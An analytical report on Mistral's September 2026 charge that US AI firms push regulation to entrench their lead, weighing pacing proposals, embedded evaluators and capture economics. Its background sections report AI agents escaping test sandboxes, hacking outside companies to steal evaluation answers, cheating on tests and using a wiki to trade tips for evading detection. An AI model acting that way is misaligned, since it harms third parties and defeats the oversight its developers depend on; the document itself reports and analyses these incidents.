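# Mistral's accusation that rival AI companies use regulation to gain market advantage, September 2026

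## Background: the AI safety debate by mid-September 2026

In September 2026 the French AI company Mistral accused some of its competitors of using regulation to gain market advantage. The industry's reputation had suffered that summer after AI systems broke into outside companies' computers during tests. Leading figures at several developers had responded by asking governments for rules, including help with slowing down their own work. Whom such rules would help depends a good deal on which companies are asking for them and what those companies sell.

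### The companies, and some terms

Mistral, a Paris-based company run by Arthur Mensch, sells language models to businesses and public bodies. It also sells a chatbot and installs models on customers' own machines. Many of its models are open-weight, meaning that Mistral publishes the trained parameters so others can run and modify them. It is far smaller than its American competitors, and in September 2026 its models were not among the strongest.

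Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, were at or near the top of the AI field. Anthropic sells the Claude models, largely to businesses and programmers, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. During the summer, the US government restricted their newest systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities to those models. AFP reported in *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026) that both companies had also filed confidential papers for a stock market listing, each hoping for a valuation near $1 trillion. OpenAI then postponed its listing, citing concerns about AI safety.

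Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini models. Google also earns money from search, advertising and cloud computing, so it depends less than the other developers on selling models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. By September 2026 it had become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, though much of the press still called it xAI.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes them as the large systems "that can handle the most complex tasks". The standard rises as companies release better models, so a company can fall behind even if its products don't get worse. AI agents caused the summer's incidents. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and some freedom to carry out tasks by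 itself.

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve an industry, or its leading firms, instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because they can turn it to their own benefit, for example by keeping new competitors away. In AI the worry is mostly about cost and timing. A safety audit that OpenAI could easily afford might be a serious expense for a startup, and a rule that slows every company down might favor whichever is already ahead. By mid-September several technology investors were making this charge against Anthropic, saying it wanted the authorities to freeze a ranking in which it held first place, AFP reported.

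A charge of this kind needs a caller with a product. People who sell no models can be wrong about the danger, or can propose a bad law, but they have no market position to strengthen. (Their law might still help the leading firms by accident. That would be a fault in the law, and no evidence about anyone's motives.)

### The incidents of the summer

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). To score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, the agents took the answers from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents used two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.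 Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and reported it to law enforcement. Nolan reported that OpenAI did not connect the activity to its own testing until days later. That delay is arguably the worst part of the incident, because OpenAI did not know during those days what its models had done.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the episode the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for the new capabilities. OpenAI shut the research prototype down and restricted access to it. Several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the "critical" risk level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI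 had not confirmed this.

About a week after OpenAI did, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, the Associated Press reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By early September, Meta had acknowledged a similar incident.

Outside researchers then found an earlier episode that OpenAI had not made public. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board to exchange tips for evading restrictions and detection.

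People disagree about how much alarm the incidents justify. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports security experts' view that they call for tighter oversight, not panic. The incidents are good evidence that leading developers could not reliably contain their own agents during tests, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, as some of the people in the next few pages believe. For the accusation of self-interest, the size of the danger matters less than the fact that the break-ins happened and outside companies were the victims. Even if someone later sought an advantage from regulation, nobody invented the summer's events for that purpose.

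### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, without stopping development. The website "Pacing the Frontier" carries a short public statement on the subject, with its signatories' names and comments. It went up on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A day later the number had passed 1,200.

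The signatories, who work for frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to slow AI development later if necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They particularly feared that AI systems would start to design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. They argued for involving governments because every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, since a less cautious rival would take its place.

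Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief AI scientist; and senior people at Google DeepMind. OpenAI also published its own position, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI development may at some point speed up so much that "the world will need to pace" it.

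The signatories' comments on the site show how little they had agreed on. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, The Decoder reported.

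Although nonprofits helped, the call came from people whose employers sell models, so it is at least open to an accusation of self-interest. It is harder to say what advantage those employers would have gained. The signatories proposed no rule that a small company would have had to obey. A coordinated slowdown, if one ever resulted, could preserve the companies' current ranking, which would suit the leaders. But unless it also bound the companies behind them, it would give those companies time to catch up.

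### Calls from people with no AI product

On 3 September the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) through the New York State Assembly. They pointed to AI agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and called this behaviour "a warning shot to us all". They argued that if researchers could not reliably prevent it, much of the digital infrastructure that society runs on was at risk.

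The same day Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), which also noted that OpenAI released its newest model, Astra, on that very day. (Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, has OpenAI delaying Astra's launch the following week to strengthen safeguards. The two accounts may concern different stages of the release.)

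*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. The term usually means AI that surpasses people at almost everything, but their definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying such systems. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.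 Companies that broke the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also require the United States to seek international agreements with the same aims.

The two lawmakers relied heavily on the summer's incidents in their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. They also used the companies' own promises against them. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause or delay new models if its safety procedures fell behind, and Meta and OpenAI had made similar pledges in 2025. In a letter to the companies, Sanders's office called their conduct "a betrayal of your own stated commitments".

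In mid-September the bill had only been announced. Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September. It would require companies to submit plans before developing advanced AI and to get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but thought that "a more measured approach is necessary". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

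It is hard to read the bill as a favour to companies that sell models, since neither sponsor sells them and the bill would halt the work on which Anthropic and OpenAI had staked their futures. A few employees of those two companies and their competitors still supported it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it, saying "we shouldn't be playing such games", and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed it in a personal capacity. Such employees are hard to classify, because their pay comes from selling models but they backed a law that would halt their employers' work.

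### Two departures

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some of the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, dates the announcement to 9 September and describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days.

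Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Sceptics have long suspected that such warnings are advertising, because they make the companies' products sound very powerful, and the planned stock market listings had strengthened that suspicion. Coxon, who had resigned and no longer had Anthropic's products to sell, denied that it was a "marketing stunt". There was more reason to suspect Hubinger, who still worked there, although companies don't usually attract customers by warning that they might help to kill everyone.

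Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, urged countries that week to put in place "cast-iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI "before it is too late". On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman and Musk supported him.

The second warning came on Monday 14 September from Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher who had left Google DeepMind in July. He wrote, "I earnestly believe that AI has the potential to kill us all," and added that time to prevent it might be running out, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that he remained optimistic about developing AI safely and had moved to BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety. Such an organisation may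 well gain from public concern about AI, but it has no models to protect from competition. Josh Engels, another researcher who had left Google DeepMind, warned that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years, according to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026).

On the morning of Tuesday 15 September, Chughtai's post was still recent news, and Sanders and Casar had not yet introduced their bill. Amodei had published his essay, the most detailed appeal from a company that sells models, three days earlier.

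## What Mistral said

Mistral responded to the American calls for slower AI progress on 15 September, in a statement to the news agency AFP. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) had presented the full text of Amodei's essay to French readers on the day it came out. The passages AFP quoted from Mistral's statement dealt more with the dangers of AI agents than with anyone's proposals.

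### The statement of 15 September

According to AFP, Mistral acknowledged that AI models become powerful actors once they have some freedom to act and access to tools. A model without tools can only produce text, which a person can ignore, but one with a command line and some passwords can change files, send messages or log in to other computers before anyone has looked at its work. Having acknowledged this, Mistral could not easily dismiss the summer's incidents as hype.

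Mistral added that the risk was not only technical, and that negligent deployment of agents had already caused serious consequences in recent months. It did not say who had been negligent, but readers could infer that it meant OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the developers that had admitted to break-ins.

Mistral also said in the statement that safe deployment requires suitable computing infrastructure, appropriate oversight and a strict separation of access rights. Separating access rights means that each agent can open only the files and systems its task requires, which limits the damage it can do if it goes wrong.

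This advice fits OpenAI's July incident fairly well. The agents' escape was a failure of infrastructure, and OpenAI's delay in recognising them as its own was a failure of oversight. Access rights might have helped less, since the agents hacked into systems they had no permission to enter.

Mistral made the accusation in a single sentence, saying that some actors were using the period to strengthen their market position by promoting rules designed to favour them at their competitors' expense.

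Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, add that Mistral noted that the risks had already been clear for months. They paraphrase Mistral, so the exact meaning is uncertain. Mistral may have been questioning why the leading companies were asking for rules only now if everyone already knew of the danger. That is a weak reason for suspicion, because OpenAI disclosed its break-in just eight weeks before Mistral's statement, and the "Pacing the Frontier" appeal, which Amodei signed, came a week after the disclosure. But Mistral may instead have meant that the developers knew about the danger and ran their agents carelessly anyway, which would be harder to answer.

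### "Actors" and "incumbents"

The news agencies' versions of the accusation differ slightly. In the French dispatch, Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026), Mistral accuses certain actors in the sector of trying to "renforcer leur position de marché" (strengthen their market position). In English, Loeve and colleagues quote Mistral as saying that "Some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position" by "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors".

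An incumbent is a company that already leads its market, and a company can only consolidate a position that is already strong. The English wording is therefore narrower than the French, which could describe any company trying to strengthen its position, including Mistral. The English also makes it clearer that the complaint is about leading companies trying to keep their lead.

I would be a mistake to build much on this difference.

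"Acteur" is a common French word for a company in a market, and a translator at Mistral or Reuters may just have wanted something less vague than "actors". Both versions contain the more serious charge that somebody drew up the rules to favour certain companies.

Neither agency quotes Mistral naming a company. Loeve and colleagues call the targets "US rivals" in their own words, and AFP reports the statement alongside the investors' complaints about Anthropic. The journalists were very probably right, given who had been calling for rules that week.

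A bigger problem is that Mistral didn't name a rule, so anyone checking its sentence against a text has to choose which text to use. By 15 September there were several candidates. Amodei wanted slower progress and a waiver from competition law so that leading developers could work on safety together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced that day that they were working on a body to oversee AI risks. Three American states had passed frontier safety laws, and Sanders and Casar had announced their ban. These would affect Mistral in quite different ways, and part of Amodei's proposal was voluntary, so it was not regulation.

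### Mensch's post and interviews

Mensch had been blunter the day before, in a post on X on 14 September. He told companies not to slow down in designing, developing and creating their own AI models and systems, and promised that there would then be no apocalypse for them, AFP reported. He seems to have been addressing businesses that use AI, which are also Mistral's customers, and apparently meant a commercial apocalypse. The joke does not answer Hubinger or Coxon, who were worried about people dying.

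The view behind the joke dated back to at least November 2023, when European lawmakers were considering rules for the general-purpose models underneath AI applications. Mensch objected that "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He compared language models to the programming language C. Governments ban malicious software written in C, but they don't ban C itself. He argued that nothing in the models' behaviour justified treating them differently.

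The comparison between AI and a programming language was stronger in 2023 than it is now. A program written in C may crash or corrupt a file, but it will not search another company's computers for exam answers unless somebody has written it to do that. OpenAI's agents did so in July without being told to. Mistral conceded much of this point in its statement of 15 September, since a tool that becomes a powerful actor is no longer much like a programming language.

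Early in 2026 Mensch shifted from criticizing the rules to criticizing the people asking for them. Amodei had published a long essay on AI's dangers in January, and in February Altman had suggested an international AI agency modelled on the one for atomic energy. Mensch said warnings of extreme risk were often "distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He considered such risks still science fiction.

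By June, the complaint was about competition. In franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), published on 10 June, Mensch denounced his American competitors' "marketing de la peur" (marketing of fear) and warned that it would solidify monopolies. According to franceinfo's summary of his view, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation simply to stop their competitors from catching up.

That was six weeks before OpenAI disclosed its break-in, and three months before Amodei's September essay. Mensch therefore did not invent the accusation in September to get out of an awkward debate. But he also reached his verdict before he could have read the September proposals, so it is less likely that he based it on their contents.

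On 29 September Mensch changed the charge again, telling CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, notes that Mensch spoke a day after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not met the company's safety standards. Earlier that month an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission.

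A company could want to hide negligence without wanting to hold back competitors, or the reverse. The new charge, of hiding negligence, has some merit. Talk of human extinction may well draw attention away from the duller question of who left a test environment connected to the internet, and OpenAI had kept quiet about its agents' takeover of the German wiki. But people who wanted slower progress talked about the break-ins constantly, because these were their best evidence, and that would be a strange way to hide negligence.

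Mistral itself had no plans to slow down. Constantin reported that Mensch told CNBC the American lead was "not extremely large" and that he expected Mistral's next model to narrow it "very significantly". Ten days later he promised that Mistral would catch up with the American giants within months, and again played down the apocalyptic risks, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). At the end of October Mistral released a new model for download, promising companies more control over their cybersecurity, Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported.

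### Deployment or development

Mistral and the American developers agree that agents are dangerous but disagree about the remedy. Mensch told CNBC that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies therefore need systems to contain them. Mistral supplies its customers with systems for monitoring agents. Mensch wants companies to deploy agents more carefully, while Amodei also wants developers to improve their models more slowly.

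Mensch's remedy has considerable merit because a company can isolate its test machines this week, without a treaty or a new law, and better isolation addresses what went wrong in July. Slower progress alone would not have fixed OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was arguably closer to Mensch's remedy than to Amodei's, because OpenAI withheld one model without promising to build the next more slowly.

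It is less clear what "deployment" covers. One of the two models in OpenAI's break-in was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. If deployment means giving a model to customers, careful deployment would not have prevented that part of the incident. Mistral could reasonably reply that deployment covers any use of an agent, including a developer's own tests. But that definition would also include much of development, because developers have to give their models tools to find out what the models can do.

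The more important disagreement is about whether containment can keep up with the models. A test environment that contains this year's models may not contain next year's, and a more capable agent may be better at avoiding its monitors. Supporters of pacing want time to improve containment before the models outgrow it. Many also fear self-improving AI, and strict access rights are of limited use if people no longer understand what an agent is doing with its access. Mensch did not address this argument in his public remarks in September. He could answer it by showing that containment improves at least as fast as the models do, but events over the summer gave little reason to assume that it does.

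None of this settles whether the American companies were seeking an advantage. Mensch could be wrong about the remedy and right about his competitors.

### Motive, design and effect

Mistral's accusation conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the companies ask for rules because they want an advantage. The second is that somebody designed the rules to give them one. The third is that the rules would give them an advantage once in force, whatever anyone intended.

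Motive is the hardest to establish. The best evidence would be internal documents or a record of what executives told their investors in private. Without those, an outsider has to rely on conduct, especially whether a company does things that cost it money. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing and cancelled a model, both of which look expensive. That is some evidence against the simplest version of Mensch's charge, though a company may also do such things to protect its reputation after a bad summer.

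O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, wrote that he had signed the July statement because he agreed with it, and that he believed everyone he knew who had signed it was sincere. He suspected that people look for ulterior motives partly out of fear, since it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they said. His testimony helps a little, because he knows some of the people involved. But he could vouch only for his acquaintances, and an employee's beliefs may have little to do with why a company lobbies. Sincerity also doesn't exclude self-interest, since an executive may believe that AI could kill everyone and also be pleased that the proposed safeguards would burden a competitor.

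The claim about design is easier to check, because proposals have texts. The useful evidence is a provision that favours large developers and has no good safety reason behind it. Suppose a law required a costly outside audit of every AI model, however weak. The danger comes mainly from the most capable models, so safety would not explain why the law covered the rest, and one would start to wonder who had asked for it. A law with a compute threshold, meaning that it applies only above a certain amount of computation used in training, would be less suspicious in this respect, as it would leave most small developers alone. (The choice of threshold could still be self-serving.)

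Amodei had already answered this part of the accusation in August, when critics in Silicon Valley made it. He wrote on X that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026). His statement doesn't prove this, but critics can check it by reading the proposals to see whether they put the heavier burden on companies like Anthropic.

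A rule's effect on competition depends on what it costs and who has to comply. Economists speak of raising rivals' costs when a company gains by supporting a requirement that burdens its competitors more than itself. For example, a hypothetical $10 million annual audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $100 million. The audit would put the small developer at a disadvantage even if the large one favoured it for excellent reasons.

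A slowdown that applied to Mistral too would keep the company behind just when Mensch was expecting to catch up, but Mistral would be among the main beneficiaries of one that applied only to the most advanced developers. The accusation is therefore much more plausible against the first kind of slowdown than the second, even if the same executives propose both for the same reasons.

Someone voting on a law should usually give more weight to its design and effect than to its supporters' motives, because a good rule is still good when a selfish company supports it. Motives matter most when the public has to take a company's word for something, such as how an unreleased model behaved in a test no outsider saw.

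## Anthropic's proposal to slow AI progress, and who joined it

Three days before Mistral's statement, Amodei called on frontier AI companies to pace their development (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. This was a change from January, when he considered slowing AI basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to Puel (*Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, 2026).

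### Why Amodei changed his mind

One of Amodei's two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. He wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

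The other reason was OpenAI's July break-in. It did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation to support this. He also thought every frontier developer should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it, because milder break-ins had happened at other companies, including his own.

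In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. He compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models are much more informative, and that if a slowdown gained even a year or two, researchers could use it to greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

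Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023 and had overtaken it by September 2026. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The timing fits Mistral's accusation and Amodei's explanation about equally well, because the models became dangerous over the same three years in which Anthropic took the lead.

### Embedded evaluators

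The first of the three steps in Amodei's plan is for every frontier AI company to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Without them, a company that agreed to slow down would have to take its competitors' word that they were slowing down too.

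Anthropic already publishes safety reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) took this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

This was the only step Anthropic committed to. Amodei asked governments to require the same by law of other frontier companies, which are Anthropic's competitors.

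Anthropic kept the promise fairly quickly. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents had hacked.

The terms for outside evaluators are a little weaker than they first sounded. Nolan reported in September that Amodei had said the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, confirmed that Anthropic has no veto over what METR's six staff members publish. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can make METR redact certain sensitive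 findings, which is surely a kind of editorial control. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as those that would help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic also counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and outsiders would need some of that information to tell whether a company had slowed down.

Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also makes part of its money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

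Karpf doubted that the arrangement could work. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees working beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that if Anthropic's backers match the salaries, the evaluators are not independent. He compared the plan to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it audited. Amodei had compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

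In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) made a similar case against METR in particular. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might well have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

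These objections are serious, but they mostly concern the check being too weak. A weak check on Anthropic does not harm Mistral, though it would help Anthropic in another way, by giving it a reputation for openness that it had not fully earned.

Competitors would have a stronger complaint if governments made the step compulsory. The cost would then depend on what the law required. Six evaluators on $400,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year, which any serious model developer could afford. Anthropic plans to spend $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, which would be too much for many smaller developers, but that money is meant to build a new field, so it is a poor guide to the cost of monitoring one company. Evaluators are also scarce, and if every developer needed a team at once, the smaller ones might have to wait longest. Amodei asked that the requirement apply only to frontier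 companies, which would exempt most developers but not one that had nearly caught up.

### Coordination between companies, then governments

Amodei's second step is for frontier AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government help, including an antitrust waiver. As of September, the proposal bound no one. Anthropic did not promise to slow down if the others refused, and Amodei did not specify a rate. Under such limits, each company would make some improvements later than it could have.

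Mistral's location would not exempt it from the limits, since France is a democracy, but its models might, because they were not among the strongest in September. In his summary of the steps, Amodei did not say how capable a developer's models must be before it counts as a frontier company. Mensch was promising to catch up within months. If he was right, the limits would start applying to Mistral at about the time it became a real competitor. He could fairly call that bad for Mistral, but it is hard to see how a rule about dangerous models could treat a newcomer with an equally dangerous model differently.

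For the third step, Amodei asked the United States and other democratic governments to seek verifiable agreements with authoritarian governments where possible. They could start with something in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, Nolan reported. Anthropic can do little beyond asking governments to pursue these agreements.

Karpf concluded that Amodei was offering "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and wanted the industry to regulate itself. He also complained that Amodei wanted the government to force Anthropic's practices on everyone else. These complaints conflict somewhat. The second step, as Amodei first described it, does look like self-regulation because the companies would set the limits, but in the first step he explicitly asked for a legal requirement. Karpf's argument that AI companies should not write the details is stronger.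 He also noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, could already do more to hold them liable for harm.

### Who gains if everyone slows down

The claim in Amodei's essay that most helps Mistral's case is that coordination would let developers do the necessary safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

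He may have meant only that no participating company would fall behind another. The July signatories had wanted coordination for much the same reason. But the leading developers also have a commercial advantage over the companies behind them, and his sentence applies to that advantage too.

Whether the leading developers would keep their lead depends on the kind of limit. If a leading developer's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability, a follower's scores 80, and each company gains 20 points a year, the follower is one year behind.

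If a rule halves both companies' speed, the follower stays 20 points behind but needs two years instead of one to reach the leader's current level. If the rule halves only the leader's speed, the follower catches up after two years, at 120 points. A rule could also set a ceiling, say 110 points, that no company may pass until the safeguards are ready. The leader reaches the ceiling in six months and has to wait, so the follower catches up a year later even though the rule binds both companies.

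Mistral's accusation is therefore right about a uniform speed limit but wrong about the other two. Amodei's wording could describe any of the three. A limit on the "rate" of progress sounds like a speed limit, but a requirement to wait until evaluators confirm that a model is safe is more like a ceiling. And because he addressed only frontier companies, a developer far enough behind could continue at full speed. If such followers were free to catch up, the leaders would lose some commercial advantage, so Amodei must have thought either that the followers were too far behind to matter or that the limits would apply to them in time.

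Real progress is not this steady, and Amodei's first reason for slowing down is that it is becoming less steady. If AI increasingly builds the next AI, the company with the best model may improve fastest and so extend its lead. That company would lose the most from a limit on the pace of progress. A company that is behind should want the limit even if it applied to everyone, because otherwise it would fall further behind each month. Mensch presumably doesn't expect this, as he told CNBC that the American lead was not extremely large. People who share his view of the technology will be more suspicious of Amodei's plan than those who share Amodei's view.

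Anthropic may also have had another motive, unrelated to Mistral. It led OpenAI and Google by a margin that either could erase with one good model, and a slowdown among the three would protect that lead. This is roughly what the technology investors meant when they accused Anthropic of wanting to freeze the ranking.

### What Altman and Musk agreed to

Altman replied to the essay within hours. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea, and promised that OpenAI would have them too. Musk replied only, "Dario is right."

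The competing laboratories agreed on rather little, although Cheng called it a rare moment for them to agree on something so critical. Altman made one commitment, to the evaluators, and gave no date or terms. He accepted the principle of pacing without saying how much OpenAI would slow down, or under what conditions. Musk made no commitment for SpaceX's AI business. He had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and announced xAI a few months later, so his support for slower progress is not a reliable guide to what he will do.

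Grech noted that by 17 September, five days after the essay, neither of them had defended the idea in public, although President Trump had already rejected it. Five days may not be long enough to conclude much.

If the plan mainly helped Anthropic against OpenAI and xAI, their chief executives had no commercial reason to welcome it. Altman in particular had little to gain from freezing the companies' ranking while OpenAI was second. The endorsements are therefore evidence against the investors' version of the charge, but not against Mistral's. Mistral complained about incumbents in general, and all the leading American companies might support a plan that protected them from outsiders. It is also possible that the endorsements meant little, since a chief executive whose company has just had an embarrassing security breach loses little by agreeing that everyone should be more careful.

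### The stock market listings

Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public when the essay came out. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had filed a draft with the American securities regulator in early June. Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei calls for binding AI safety rules amid IPO push* reported that a funding round before the filing had valued the company at $965 billion. Karpf added that Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion. OpenAI had also filed but then postponed its listing, citing AI safety.

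A plan like Amodei's is useful to a company about to sell shares. Investors would like a market leader to stay in the lead. They may also like a truce in which the leading companies spend less on training and keep charging for their existing models.

If Amodei designed the essay to raise Anthropic's share price, he chose a risky method, because the company's high valuation depends on growth. Few people would pay nearly $1 trillion for a company that they expected to improve its products more slowly. Amodei was also inviting governments to regulate his products more tightly when he needed investors to be confident about the company's future revenue.

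OpenAI's postponement is better evidence of sincerity than anything Altman wrote. But OpenAI itself gave safety as the explanation, and it had other reasons to wait. Investors would have asked awkward questions about the July break-in and the German wiki, and OpenAI may have expected a better price once interest in them had faded.

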